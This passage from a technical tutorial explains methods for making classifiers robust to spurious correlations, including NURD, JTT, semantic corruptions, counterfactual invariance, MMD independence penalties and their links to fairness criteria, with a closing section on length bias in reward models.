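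An image network can be thought of as a feature extractor followed by a last layer that takes a weighted sum of the features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2022 that retraining the last layer is enough to make a network robust to spurious correlations. The developer trains the whole network with ERM, then freezes the extractor and refits the last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common.

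Suppose the bird classifier's extractor outputs one number for the background and one for the shape. ERM gives them weights of 2.94 and 2.20. On balanced data the best weights are 0 and 2.20, and a hundred images may be enough to fit them because there are only two. The developer needs group labels only for those images, which should be ones the network hasn't seen because it may have memorized its training set. The method also depends on ERM having extracted the core feature, because no choice of last-layer weights will recover the shape if the network never learned to represent it.

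Zheng and colleagues try to do without the group labels. Their method takes held-out images that the network classified as waterbirds, some correctly and some wrongly, and looks for a small set of directions in the extracted features that is enough by itself to produce that answer for both. It treats these shared directions as shortcuts. It then retrains the last layer to minimize

$$\lambda\, \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ori}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{spu}}}$$

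where the numerator is the ordinary loss on the held-out images and the denominator is the loss when the last layer sees only the shortcut directions. A low ratio means that the layer predicts well overall but badly from the shortcuts.

This replaces the group labels with the assumption that whatever correct and incorrect "waterbird" predictions have in common is spurious. The assumption holds for landbirds photographed on water, but it fails for a landbird shaped like a duck, because the shape it shares with real ducks is the core feature.

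### Features that mix the label and the nuisance

Importance weighting is enough when each feature depends on either the label or the nuisance variable, but some features depend on both. For example, if waterbirds tend to be pale and water tends to be bright, the average brightness of a photograph depends on both the bird and the scenery.

Puli and colleagues built a small dataset to study this. The label y is 0 or 1, and z is a number drawn from a bell curve with variance 1. The classifier sees two features:

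$$x_1 = y - z + \text{noise (variance 9)}, \qquad x_2 = y + z + \text{noise (variance 0.01)}$$

In the training data, z averages 0.5 when y = 1 and −0.5 when y = 0. In the test data, the relation is reversed and stronger, with z averaging −0.9 when y = 1 and 0.9 when y = 0.

Suppose a developer removes the correlation perfectly, so that z averages zero for both labels. Then z no longer predicts y, but x₂ still does, since it is y plus a disturbance. The best predictor on the randomized data relies mostly on x₂ and is 72.5% accurate there. But in the test data, x₂ averages 0.1 when y = 1 and 0.9 when y = 0, so the relationship is reversed. The predictor's test accuracy, calculated directly, is 44%, which is worse than guessing.

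The sum x₁ + x₂ avoids this problem because the z terms cancel, leaving 2y plus noise whatever the relation between y and z. A predictor based on the sum is only about 63% accurate, but this holds on both the randomized data and the test data.

The two predictors can be told apart using only the randomized data, by checking whether z helps predict y once the predictor's input is known. Given x₂, z helps a lot, because subtracting z from x₂ leaves y almost exactly, but given only the sum, z adds nothing. Puli and colleagues require that z add nothing given a *representation* r(x), a summary of the input, which means that y and z must be independent given r(x) under the nuisance-randomized distribution.

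They prove that, in every setting of the nuisance-varying family, the best prediction from any such representation has an average log-likelihood at least as high as a prediction that ignores the input. If one of these representations contains all the information about the label that the others contain, it has the highest average log-likelihood of them in every setting, and the developer can find it by choosing the one with the most information about the label in the randomized data.

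### Nuisance-randomized distillation

Their algorithm, *nuisance-randomized distillation* (NURD), has two steps. The randomization step computes the importance weights. The distillation step trains a representation and a predictor on the weighted data to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\perp}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid r(x))\big] - \lambda\, I_{p_\perp}\big(y;\, z \mid r(x)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second is the mutual information between the label and the nuisance variable given the representation. This mutual information is zero when the requirement holds, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

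Optimizing this directly can fail because training can get stuck at a representation that records only the background. Such a representation meets the requirement, since background and label are independent in the weighted data, but it is useless for prediction. Adding a little information about the bird may raise the penalty by more than it improves the prediction. Puli and colleagues therefore penalize the mutual information between z and the pair (y, r(x)), which also rules out representations of the background alone.

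The method trains a third model, the *critic*, to estimate this quantity because it can't be computed exactly for a neural network. The critic receives triples of label, representation and nuisance value z. In half of the triples, z comes from the same image as the label and representation, and in the other half it comes from a random image. The better the critic can distinguish the two halves, the more information the representation and label share with z. The method updates the critic repeatedly between updates of the main network to keep its estimate current.

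The stricter penalty can discourage good predictors. Suppose a bird's feet identify it 90% of the time on land, but are hidden and useless on water. A good predictor would use the background to decide whether to trust the feet. This rule can satisfy the original requirement, but the stricter penalty discourages it because the representation depends on the background. Puli and colleagues prove that such cases exist. A causal diagram can help determine which form of independence to require.

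NURD was tested on three image tasks. In each, the nuisance agreed with the label in about 90% of the training images and about 10% of the test images.

| Task | Nuisance variable | ERM, test accuracy | NURD, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 0 or 1 | Most intense pixel | 10% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | Image border | 66% | 83% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | Image border | 37% | 61% |

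For the digits, 75% is the highest accuracy any model can reach without using colour. For Waterbirds, a model trained on balanced data reached 90%. The X-rays came from two collections, MIMIC and CheXpert, with most pneumonia cases from one and most healthy cases from the other. The border of an X-ray carries traces of the scanner but shows no lung tissue. Puli and colleagues say that even the improved accuracy is too low for clinical use.

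Cropping off the border leaves much of the nuisance in place, because the scanner affects the whole X-ray and some background remains around the bird. With ERM on the cropped images, test accuracy was 39% on the X-rays and 65% on Waterbirds, about the same as without cropping. Cropping also discards the border, which is useful as a measurement of the nuisance.

The results also depend on λ. With λ = 5 instead of 1, some runs on Waterbirds ended at about 50% accuracy, and the successful ones averaged 76%. Puli and colleagues advise using the largest λ that keeps training stable. They also tried generating new images for each combination of label and nuisance instead of reweighting. This gave 68% accuracy on the digits and 41% on the X-rays. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones.

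### Biased models

NURD's randomization step needs an estimate of p(y | z), a model that predicts the label from the spurious feature. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues point out that several other methods are also built around this kind of biased model. These methods differ in how they obtain the biased model and how they use it to train a second model.

In a **product of experts**, the developer supplies z and trains the biased model on it. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to sum to one over the classes k:

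$$p(y \mid x, z) = \frac{p_b(y \mid z)\; p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\sum_k p_b(k \mid z)\; p_\theta(k \mid x)}$$

Here p_b is the biased model and p_θ is the second model. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product for the correct label. With two classes, multiplying the probabilities adds their log-odds. In the bird example, the biased model already contributes 2.94 for the background, so the loss is lowest when the second model contributes only the 2.20 for the shape. The developer then discards the biased model and uses the second model alone. This method is exact only if the spurious and core features are independent given the label, since otherwise their log-odds don't simply add.

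The **debiased focal loss** also starts from a biased model trained on z, but uses it to set the weight of each example:

$$-\big(1 - p_b(y_i \mid z_i)\big)^{\gamma}\, \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

An example that the biased model classifies correctly with confidence gets little weight. With γ = 1, the bird images get weights of 0.05 and 0.95, the same 19-to-1 ratio as the importance weights. The method assumes that γ suits the data. With γ = 2, the ratio is 361 to 1, and the background matches the label in only 5% of the weighted data. The best predictor on those data again relies on the background, but it associates each background with the opposite label.

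Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson applied both methods to natural language inference in 2019, using the language model BERT. They trained the biased and main models together, but didn't let the biased model's errors change the parameters the two shared.

**Just Train Twice** (JTT) doesn't need z in training, because its biased model is an ERM model trained on the ordinary inputs for a limited time. The developer gives the examples that model misclassifies extra weight by repeating them in the second model's training data. For Waterbirds, Puli and colleagues stopped the first model after 60 passes through the data and repeated the misclassified examples 100 times. For language inference, they used two passes and six repetitions.

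JTT assumes that ERM's mistakes come from the spurious feature. This holds in the bird example, where the best ERM predictor follows the background and is wrong on exactly the 50 exceptions. If the background matched the label in only 75% of images, while the shape still matched in 90%, the best ERM predictor would follow the shape, and its 100 mistakes would be the birds with a misleading shape. With each of those counted six times, the shape would match the label in only 60% of the weighted data, while the background would still match in 75%. The second model would then rely on the background more than the first did.

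Puli and colleagues tested this by weakening the correlation in Waterbirds to 75%. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 78.6%, little better than ERM's 76.1%. On the original dataset, JTT reached 86.5% and ERM reached 72.0%.

### Destroying the core feature

A developer who has no record of the spurious feature can instead remove the core feature from the inputs. Puli and colleagues call such a transformation T a *semantic corruption*. The developer trains a biased model on the corrupted inputs T(x) and uses it in one of the methods above, whose second model takes the original inputs.

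They use several corruptions, each based on a different fact about the core feature:

- **Patch shuffling** cuts an image into small squares and rearranges them at random. A bird's outline spans many squares and disappears, while the texture of water survives.
- **N-gram shuffling** rearranges short runs of words. "Bob speaks but Jon does not" and "Jon speaks but Bob does not" contain the same words but contradict each other, so much of the meaning is in the order.
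- **Region blanking** removes the part of the input where the core feature must be, such as the centre of a chest X-ray. For language inference, removing the premise has the same effect, since nobody can tell from the hypothesis alone whether it follows.
- **Frequency and intensity filters** remove coarse patterns or bright pixels. In an X-ray the heart is a large, bright and fairly uniform shape, so both filters obscure it.

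A small example shows why shuffling can work perfectly. Each input has three numbers, two equal to z and one equal to −z. The label is the position of −z, and z also tends to be larger for some labels than for others. Shuffling hides the position of −z, which is the core feature, but the three numbers still add up to z. A biased model trained on the shuffled numbers can therefore predict the label as well as one trained on z, but no better.

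In general the correction is only as good as the match between the two biased models. Let p_T be the training distribution reweighted with the corrupted inputs in place of z. Puli and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert p_\perp - p_T \rVert_1 \le m\,\epsilon$$

The left side is the total difference between the ideal reweighted distribution and the one the developer gets. On the right, ε is the root-mean-square difference between p(y | T(x)) and p(y | z). The factor m bounds the typical size of 1/p(y | T(x)), so the bound is loose when the biased model gives some correct labels very low probabilities. The developer can't calculate ε without knowing z.

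The developer can check how much of the core feature survives. Puli and colleagues did this on a version of Waterbirds where background and label were independent, so only the bird could help predict the label. A model trained on whole images was 86% accurate. Accuracy fell to 73% with 56-pixel patches and to 58%, close to chance, with 14-pixel patches. On the data with the spurious correlation, biased models trained on patches that small were still at least 85% accurate, so most of their accuracy must have come from the background.

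### Results with corrupted inputs

The table shows test accuracy for NURD and worst-group accuracy for JTT. In the X-ray task, the label is cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and the recorded nuisance is the hospital. The NURD test sets again reverse a 90% correlation. Random crops and added noise are comparisons because neither targets the core feature.

| Input to the biased model | NURD, Waterbirds | NURD, X-rays | JTT, Waterbirds |
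|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded nuisance | 87.2% | 81.7% | – |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% | 89.0% |
| Blanked centre | 86.9% | 78.7% | 88.2% |
| Frequency filter | 83.5% | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| Intensity filter | 86.9% | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| Random crops | 73.7% | 59.9% | 75.0% |
| Added noise | 82.0% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Original images | under 70% | – | 86.5% |
| No biased model (ERM) | 68.0% | 65.3% | 72.0% |

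On Waterbirds, three of the four corruptions worked almost as well as labelling the background of every image. Most of NURD's gain disappeared when its biased model was given the original images with the birds intact, so the gain depended mainly on the corruption. JTT gained only one to three points on the standard dataset, but when the correlation was weakened to 75%, shuffling patches raised its score from 78.6% to 84.6%. Adding noise helped NURD on Waterbirds more than one might expect. Puli and colleagues explain that the background fills most of the image and the bird only a small part, so the same noise hides more of the bird than of the background.

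For language inference, they trained BERT on MNLI. They tested product of experts and the debiased focal loss on HANS, where the recorded nuisances were three kinds of overlap between premise and hypothesis. For JTT, the nuisance was a negation word in the hypothesis, and the figures are for the worst MNLI group.

| Input to the biased model | Product of experts, HANS | Debiased focal loss, HANS | JTT, MNLI |
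|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded nuisances | 66.3% | 69.3% | – |
| Shuffled words | 66.7% | 68.4% | 74.3% |
| Hypothesis only | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.1% |
| Original sentences | – | – | 71.3% |
| No biased model (ERM) | 63.6% | 63.6% | 67.9% |

These gains are smaller, and the HANS figures vary by one or two points between runs. Removing the premise helps less than shuffling because it also removes the overlap between the sentences, which is the nuisance that HANS tests. The improvement doesn't carry over to sentence pairs that people had edited to change the label, where ERM averaged 68.8%, product of experts with shuffled words 68.4%, and the debiased focal loss with shuffled words 65.5%.

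The corruptions still require some nuisance labels. Puli and colleagues chose the patch size or filter strength using validation data that reflected the nuisance. They used a validation set weighted to make nuisance and label independent for NURD, group labels for JTT, and 1,000 examples from the HANS training set for the other two methods. These settings can matter a great deal. On the X-rays, NURD with the intensity filter ranged from 57.1% to 71.0% depending on the threshold, and the lower figure is worse than ERM. Patch shuffling was less sensitive, ranging from 74.3% to 77.0%.

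A corruption that destroys everything does little harm to NURD, because the biased model predicts at random, the weights are equal, and the result is ordinary ERM. A corruption that leaves part of the core feature intact is more harmful. If the biased model can still detect a small beak, the second model learns to ignore beaks. The corruption can also destroy the nuisance. Puli and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cows and penguins whose training photographs often show a dog next to the cow. Shuffling the patches breaks up both animals, so the biased model doesn't learn to use the dog, and the final classifier may still treat a dog as evidence of a cow.

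## Using a causal diagram to choose an independence penalty

Besides reweighting the examples, a developer who has recorded z can add a penalty to the training loss that grows when the classifier's predictions are statistically related to z. A *marginal penalty* compares predictions on all images with water to predictions on all images with land, while a *conditional penalty* makes this comparison separately for waterbirds and landbirds.

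The two penalties can favour very different classifiers, and the training data don't show which one to use. The choice depends on how the data were generated, which a developer can describe with a causal diagram.

### Reading a causal diagram

A causal diagram shows variables joined by arrows. An arrow from a to b means that changing a, with everything else held fixed, can change b. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, distinguish two kinds of diagram by the direction of the arrow between the input and the label:

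- In **anti-causal** data, the label causes the input. A bird's species determines its shape, and the shape affects the photograph. In the same way, a film reviewer decides how many stars to give and then writes a text to explain the rating.
- In **causal-direction** data, the input causes the label. Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful, so the text earns the votes.

In both cases, z also affects the input. The background changes the photograph, and a reviewer's sentiment changes the text of the review. Even if neither the label nor z causes the other, they can be associated for one of two reasons.

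*Confounding* means that something else affects both the label and the spurious feature. People who buy books may write more positive reviews than people who buy clothes, and may also be more willing to mark reviews as helpful. Positive reviews will then have more helpful votes, even if sentiment has no effect on votes.

*Selection* means that the label and z both affect which examples enter the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, the horror films in the dataset will have higher ratings than the comedies, even if the two genres are equally good overall.

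The arrows also determine which variables should be independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. Two variables are usually associated if a path of arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Looking only at examples that share one value of a variable on the path usually closes the path, so it no longer contributes to the association. The exception is a variable that two arrows on the path point to, such as a film's number of reviews, which both its genre and its quality affect. A path through such a variable starts out closed, and looking only at films with many reviews opens it.

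### Counterfactual invariance

Let x(z) be the input as it would have been if the nuisance variable had had the value z and all else had been the same. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to z if

$$f(x(z)) = f(x(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

except in cases with probability zero. For the bird classifier, this means that a gull gets the same prediction on a lake and in a forest. A dataset normally contains only one photograph of each pair, so a developer can't check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a consequence of invariance that ordinary data can reveal.

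They divide the input into three parts according to what causes what:

| Part of the input | Affected by z | Causal link with the label | Bird photographs | Helpfulness of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-free part, $x_z^\perp$ | No | Possible | Bird's shape | Topic |
| Label-free part, $x_y^\perp$ | Possible | No | Background | Praise or complaint that doesn't help a shopper |
| Mixed part, $x_{y\wedge z}$ | Yes | Yes | Overall brightness | Detail, if enthusiastic reviewers write more |

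A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the z-free part. The developer doesn't have to find this part in the pixels or words. The diagram is enough to derive how the z-free part relates to z, and any invariant predictor must have the same relation. Veitch and colleagues prove that f(x) satisfies the following conditions if f is counterfactually invariant:

| Structure of the data | What invariance implies |
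|---|---|
| Anti-causal | f(x) is independent of z among examples with the same label |
| Causal direction, possible confounding, no selection | f(x) is independent of z overall |
| Causal direction, possible selection, no confounding, purely spurious association | f(x) is independent of z among examples with the same label |

An association is *purely spurious* if, once z and the z-free part are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. The theorem doesn't cover causal-direction data with both confounding and selection.

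Each row follows from the path rules. In the bird data, every path from shape to background goes through the species. Webbed feet are therefore associated with water backgrounds in the dataset as a whole, but not among waterbirds alone.

In the review data with confounding, the path from topic to sentiment runs through the votes and then the type of product. Topic and product type both affect the votes, so their arrows meet there and close the path. Looking only at reviews with many votes would open it. Among those reviews, one on a dull topic probably came from a category with generous voters, such as books, and is therefore more likely to be positive.

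Selecting the data opens the path between votes and sentiment, and holding the votes fixed closes it. But if sentiment also affected the votes through the mixed part, holding the votes fixed would open another path, so the last row applies only if the association is purely spurious.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of predictions

Both penalties use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

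$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{\omega \in \Omega} \big( \mathbb{E}_{P}[\omega] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\omega] \big)$$

Here ω is a function that gives every prediction a score. The MMD is the largest difference in average score that any function in the set Ω can produce. With a suitable Ω, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Comparing only the average predictions would miss some differences. For instance, a classifier might always output 0.5 on water, but output 0 and 1 equally often on land.

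The squared MMD equals the average similarity between two predictions from P, plus the average similarity between two from Q, minus twice the average similarity between one from P and one from Q. Computing it this way avoids searching through the functions one by one. A standard measure of similarity is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

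For a nuisance variable with the values 0 and 1, the marginal penalty is

$$\text{MMD}\big(P(f(x) \mid z=0),\; P(f(x) \mid z=1)\big)$$

and for a label with the values 0 and 1, the conditional penalty is

$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(x) \mid z=0, y),\; P(f(x) \mid z=1, y)\big)$$

Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times one of these penalties, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Veitch and colleagues recommend the marginal penalty for causal-direction data with confounding and the conditional penalty for anti-causal data or selection.

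### How the penalties conflict on the bird example

In the 1,000-image bird example, let a prediction be 1 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird", and let the gap be the average prediction on water minus the average on land. For predictions that are only 0 or 1, the MMD is proportional to the size of this gap.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Gap over all birds | Gap among waterbirds | Gap among landbirds |
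|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape rule | 90% | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Background rule | 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always "waterbird" | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the most accurate with no overall gap | 55% | 0 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

A perfect classifier answers "waterbird" for 95% of the pictures with water and 5% of those with land, because those are the proportions that show waterbirds. Its gap is therefore 0.90 under the marginal penalty, almost as large as the background rule's, but zero under the conditional penalty.

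No classifier with a marginal gap of zero can be more than 55% accurate on these data, even if it can identify every bird. The one in the last row predicts "waterbird" for 53% of waterbirds on water, all waterbirds on land, no landbirds on water and 47% of landbirds on land. It treats land as evidence for a waterbird, which cancels the effect of waterbirds being more common in the pictures with water backgrounds.

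Makar and D'Amour (2022) prove in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* that the conflict is general. In their anti-causal setting, some predictors have the same loss whatever the correlation between the label and z. The best of these predictors violates marginal independence whenever the label and z are correlated.

### Tests on text

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT on several text datasets. One experiment used an artificial nuisance, z, whose counterfactuals they could construct exactly. They took 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, labelled by whether the rating was at least four stars. For z, they added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words in each review, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" in some of them. They then resampled the reviews so that z matched the label in only 30% of them, which made the suffix a useful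 predictor of the opposite label.

The rating affects the text, so these data are anti-causal and the conditional penalty is the one that matches. When Veitch and colleagues swapped the suffixes, a model trained with the conditional penalty changed its predicted label for 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only with very low accuracy on ordinary test data.

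For a more natural nuisance, they used the star rating as a proxy for the sentiment of a review and built two datasets:

- The causal-direction label was whether a review had many helpful votes. To create confounding, they used a different threshold for positive and negative reviews.
- The anti-causal label was whether the product had the tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, usually lack. Here they created the correlation by selecting reviews.

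In both training sets, sentiment matched the label 30% of the time. The test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones, and negative adjectives with positive ones. On both datasets, the penalty that fit the data's causal diagram made predictions less sensitive to these replacements. On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

The test sets also varied in how often sentiment matched the label. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the correlation reversed, and on the causal-direction data it was below chance when sentiment matched the label 80% of the time. Models with a low value of the penalty that fit the data's causal structure did better on the shifted data and somewhat worse on data like the training set.

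The results on MNLI were similar. The nuisance was the presence of a negation word in the hypothesis, which is common in pairs labelled as contradictions. Annotators wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label, so the data are anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered average accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve on BERT without a penalty. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

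Adjective swaps are a limited test because they leave the sentence's structure and much of its sentiment unchanged. The suffix experiment is more exact, but its nuisance is much simpler than sentiment.

### What invariance guarantees under distribution shift

Veitch and colleagues call two settings *causally compatible* if they share a causal diagram and the same proportion of each label, and differ only in the confounder's distribution or in the rule for selecting examples. For example, a new dataset might contain more books or include films with few reviews.

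Their guarantee concerns the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest average loss in training. In every causally compatible setting, this predictor also has the lowest average loss of all invariant predictors. The theorem applies under any of these conditions:

- The data are anti-causal.
- The data are causal-direction with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
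- The data are causal-direction with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the effects of the confounder and the z-free part on the label simply add.

For anti-causal data, the reason follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x_z^\perp) \propto p(x_z^\perp \mid y)\; p(y)$$

Neither factor on the right changes between compatible settings. In the bird example, the log-odds from shape stay at 2.20 even if the backgrounds change. The additivity condition is necessary because a confounder could otherwise change how the z-free part relates to the label. If detail increased votes for book reviews but reduced them for clothing reviews, a different mix of products would require a different predictor.

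The theorem compares only invariant predictors, and an invariant predictor can miss useful information. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the label and z are both binary, and the input is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing z can change this input, so the only invariant predictor is a constant, even though an input of 1 means that the label is 1 in every setting.

Complete invariance to negation in language inference may cause the same problem, since "not" is part of the core feature there. The problem disappears if the association is purely spurious and every value of z occurs with more than one label. The best invariant predictor then also has the lowest worst-case loss of any predictor over all compatible settings.

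### Why a zero penalty does not prove invariance

Every counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies the independence condition for its diagram, but a predictor can satisfy the condition without being invariant. For example, a bird classifier might misclassify only the 10% of birds standing furthest left when the background is water and the 10% standing furthest right when it is land. If position is independent of species and background, the classifier is 90% accurate for all four combinations of species and background, and its conditional penalty is zero. But moving every bird to the other background would change 20% of the classifier's predictions.

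Veitch and colleagues give two reasons for this gap. The penalty compares whole distributions of predictions, while invariance must hold for each example. Independence in the data also doesn't prove that z has no effect on a prediction, because the training set may lack some values of z or the diagram may omit a common cause.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that a classifier can satisfy an independence condition and still be far from counterfactually invariant. Suppose z and the prediction are both binary, and the prediction is positive half the time at each value of z. The data are then compatible with any share of predictions changing when z changes, from none to all. The paper proves that, in general, no set of independence conditions bounds this share. Among models with discrete variables that satisfy the conditions, one drawn at random has zero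 probability of being invariant.

They also prove that in almost all such models, the only invariant predictors are functions of variables that z doesn't affect, so if z affects every variable, only constant predictors remain. However, "almost all" means all except a set of probability zero, and real data may belong to that set. For example, it would be an exception if one could recover a bird's exact shape from a photograph whatever the background. Training also doesn't draw predictors at random, and in the suffix experiment the penalty reduced the number of changed predictions.

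A zero conditional penalty is useful even without invariance. Makar and D'Amour prove that, in their anti-causal setting, any predictor that is independent of z given the label has the same average loss however the label and z are correlated. The average loss is a weighted average of the losses in the groups. If waterbirds have the same loss on both backgrounds, and so do landbirds, changing how often each bird appears on each background doesn't change the average. The left-and-right classifier is 90% accurate on any mix of backgrounds, even though the background affects which birds it gets wrong.

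### Reweighting before applying the marginal penalty

The conditional penalty is hard to estimate during training because networks learn from small batches of examples, and the penalty divides each batch by label and again by z. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 examples, which would put about 150 in the smallest group on their natural review data, and smaller batches would leave far fewer.

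Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid dividing the batch by label. They first weight the examples to make label and z independent, with the same weights as the randomization step of NURD, and then apply the marginal penalty to the weighted data:

$$\sum_i w_i\, \ell\big(h(r(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \alpha\, \text{MMD}_w^2\big(P(r(x) \mid z=0),\; P(r(x) \mid z=1)\big)$$

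Here h turns the representation r(x) into a prediction, and α sets the penalty's strength. The subscript w means the MMD also uses the weights. In the weighted bird data, half of the birds on each background are waterbirds. A perfect classifier's average prediction is therefore 0.5 on both backgrounds, and the marginal penalty no longer conflicts with accuracy.

The method assumes that the data are anti-causal and that neither the label nor z causes the other. It also assumes that the label affects the input only through core features that can be recovered exactly from the input, and that every combination of label and z occurs in training. These conditions are plausible for pneumonia and sex in chest X-rays. But Makar and D'Amour point out that heart conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so the analysis would have to change if z were age.

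Reweighting alone would give the right predictor with unlimited data. The penalty helps with limited data because it rules out predictors that use the spurious feature. In a linear model, it limits the weight on the direction in which images with water and images with land differ on average. The right predictor gives this direction no weight, so the limit narrows the choice of models without excluding that predictor.

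The MMD can be near zero on training images and larger on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore choose α and the width of the similarity function by discarding every model whose MMD on validation data is significantly different from zero, and then picking the most accurate of the rest.

They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds with gulls and warblers, where background and label matched in 90% of training images. It did better than the alternatives, especially when the test correlation was far from the training one. It also helped when background and label were independent in training, as the linear analysis predicts. That advantage disappeared when they used the original scenes, many of which were hard to recognize as land or water.

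Their other test used X-rays from CheXpert, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as z. They removed many healthy women from the training data so that sex predicted pneumonia. The table shows the probability, averaged over five runs, that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random healthy one, which is 0.50 for guessing.

| Training method | Sex unrelated to pneumonia in test | Same correlation as in training |
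|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and marginal penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Marginal penalty without reweighting | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Reweighting alone | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| ERM with a penalty on large weights | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Adding the penalty to reweighting raised the score from 0.69 to 0.75 on the shifted data and barely lowered it on the original distribution. The low ERM score in the last column is surprising, since ERM can use the patient's sex there. It may reflect unstable training, as its standard error was 0.06. In the later X-ray experiments by Makar and D'Amour, which used 50 passes through the data instead of 10, ERM did best on the original distribution, but its performance fell quickly as the correlation changed.

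Those later experiments tested six correlations between sex and pneumonia. The unweighted marginal penalty produced a model that relied on sex in the opposite direction, like the 55% classifier in the bird example. The conditional penalty left some of the original reliance on sex, and the penalty's value on the training data poorly predicted its value on new data.

Makar and D'Amour used batches of 64 images, each of which would contain about two men with pneumonia on average. Such small groups are also a problem for reweighting, because each of these men gets a weight of 6.6. Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the conditional penalty on training and validation data. If the two values differ a lot, the reweighted marginal penalty is probably the better choice.

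### The same conditions as fairness criteria

Algorithmic fairness researchers use the same conditions when z is a protected attribute such as sex or race. They call independence between predictions and z *demographic parity*, and independence among people with the same true label *equalized odds*. Counterfactual invariance becomes *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. Veitch and colleagues' theorem implies that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds, depending on the causal structure.

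Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend this to a third criterion, *calibration*, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of the outcome in each group. They match each criterion to a way in which a dataset can become biased:

- **Measurement error** leads to demographic parity. Race might affect whether the police record a crime, for example, but not whether a person commits one.
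- **Selection on the label** leads to equalized odds. A hospital's data may include mainly people who had a test, when both disease and income affect who gets tested.
- **Selection on the inputs** leads to calibration. A bank may have records only for people who chose to apply, when their finances and protected attribute both affect that choice.

They tested this on census data about income by adding a simulated protected attribute and creating each kind of bias. Their fair predictor averages an ordinary model's predictions for both values of the attribute, weighted by how common each value is in the unbiased data. This predictor is counterfactually fair if the association is purely spurious.

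| Source of bias | Ordinary predictor, biased data | Ordinary predictor, unbiased data | Fair predictor, biased data | Fair predictor, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 80.3% | 77.0% | 82.0% |
| Selection on the label | 87.7% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the inputs | 86.6% | 87.0% | 86.6% | 87.0% |

In the first two cases, the fair predictor was less accurate on the biased data and more accurate on the unbiased data. It almost exactly satisfied the criterion that the theory predicts, with a difference between groups of at most 0.004. For the other two criteria, the differences ranged from 0.08 to 0.82.

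Anthis and Veitch describe each criterion as equivalent to counterfactual fairness in its matching case, which appears to contradict Fawkes and Evans. The equivalence depends on *faithfulness*, the assumption that no effects cancel out exactly. This assumption is reasonable for a predictor trained without regard to the criterion, since exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It is less safe for a predictor trained with a penalty, because training can lower the penalty by making effects cancel.

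It can also be unclear what the counterfactual is for a person. Anthis and Veitch ask whether a Black defendant's White counterpart would have had the same parents, education and neighbourhood. Equalized odds avoids this question because it depends only on observed predictions, labels and groups.

### Penalties for reward models

Recent work applies independence penalties to *reward models*, which score a language model's responses so that further training can favour the better ones. These models may give higher scores to longer responses. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) divides response length into bins and sums the marginal MMD over all pairs of bins, which means 45 comparisons for ten bins. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal representations inside the reward model. It reports that, on mathematical reasoning,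 the model's scores depend much less on length than those of strong alternatives.

People judge a response after reading it, so these data are plausibly causal-direction, and the marginal penalty matches them if there is no selection. But length may belong partly to the mixed part of the input. A longer proof may be better because it includes a step that a shorter one skips, and a strong marginal penalty would remove the credit for that step along with the preference for padding. In that case, a developer may want to reduce the effect of length without eliminating it.

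## Setting how strongly a feature may affect the prediction

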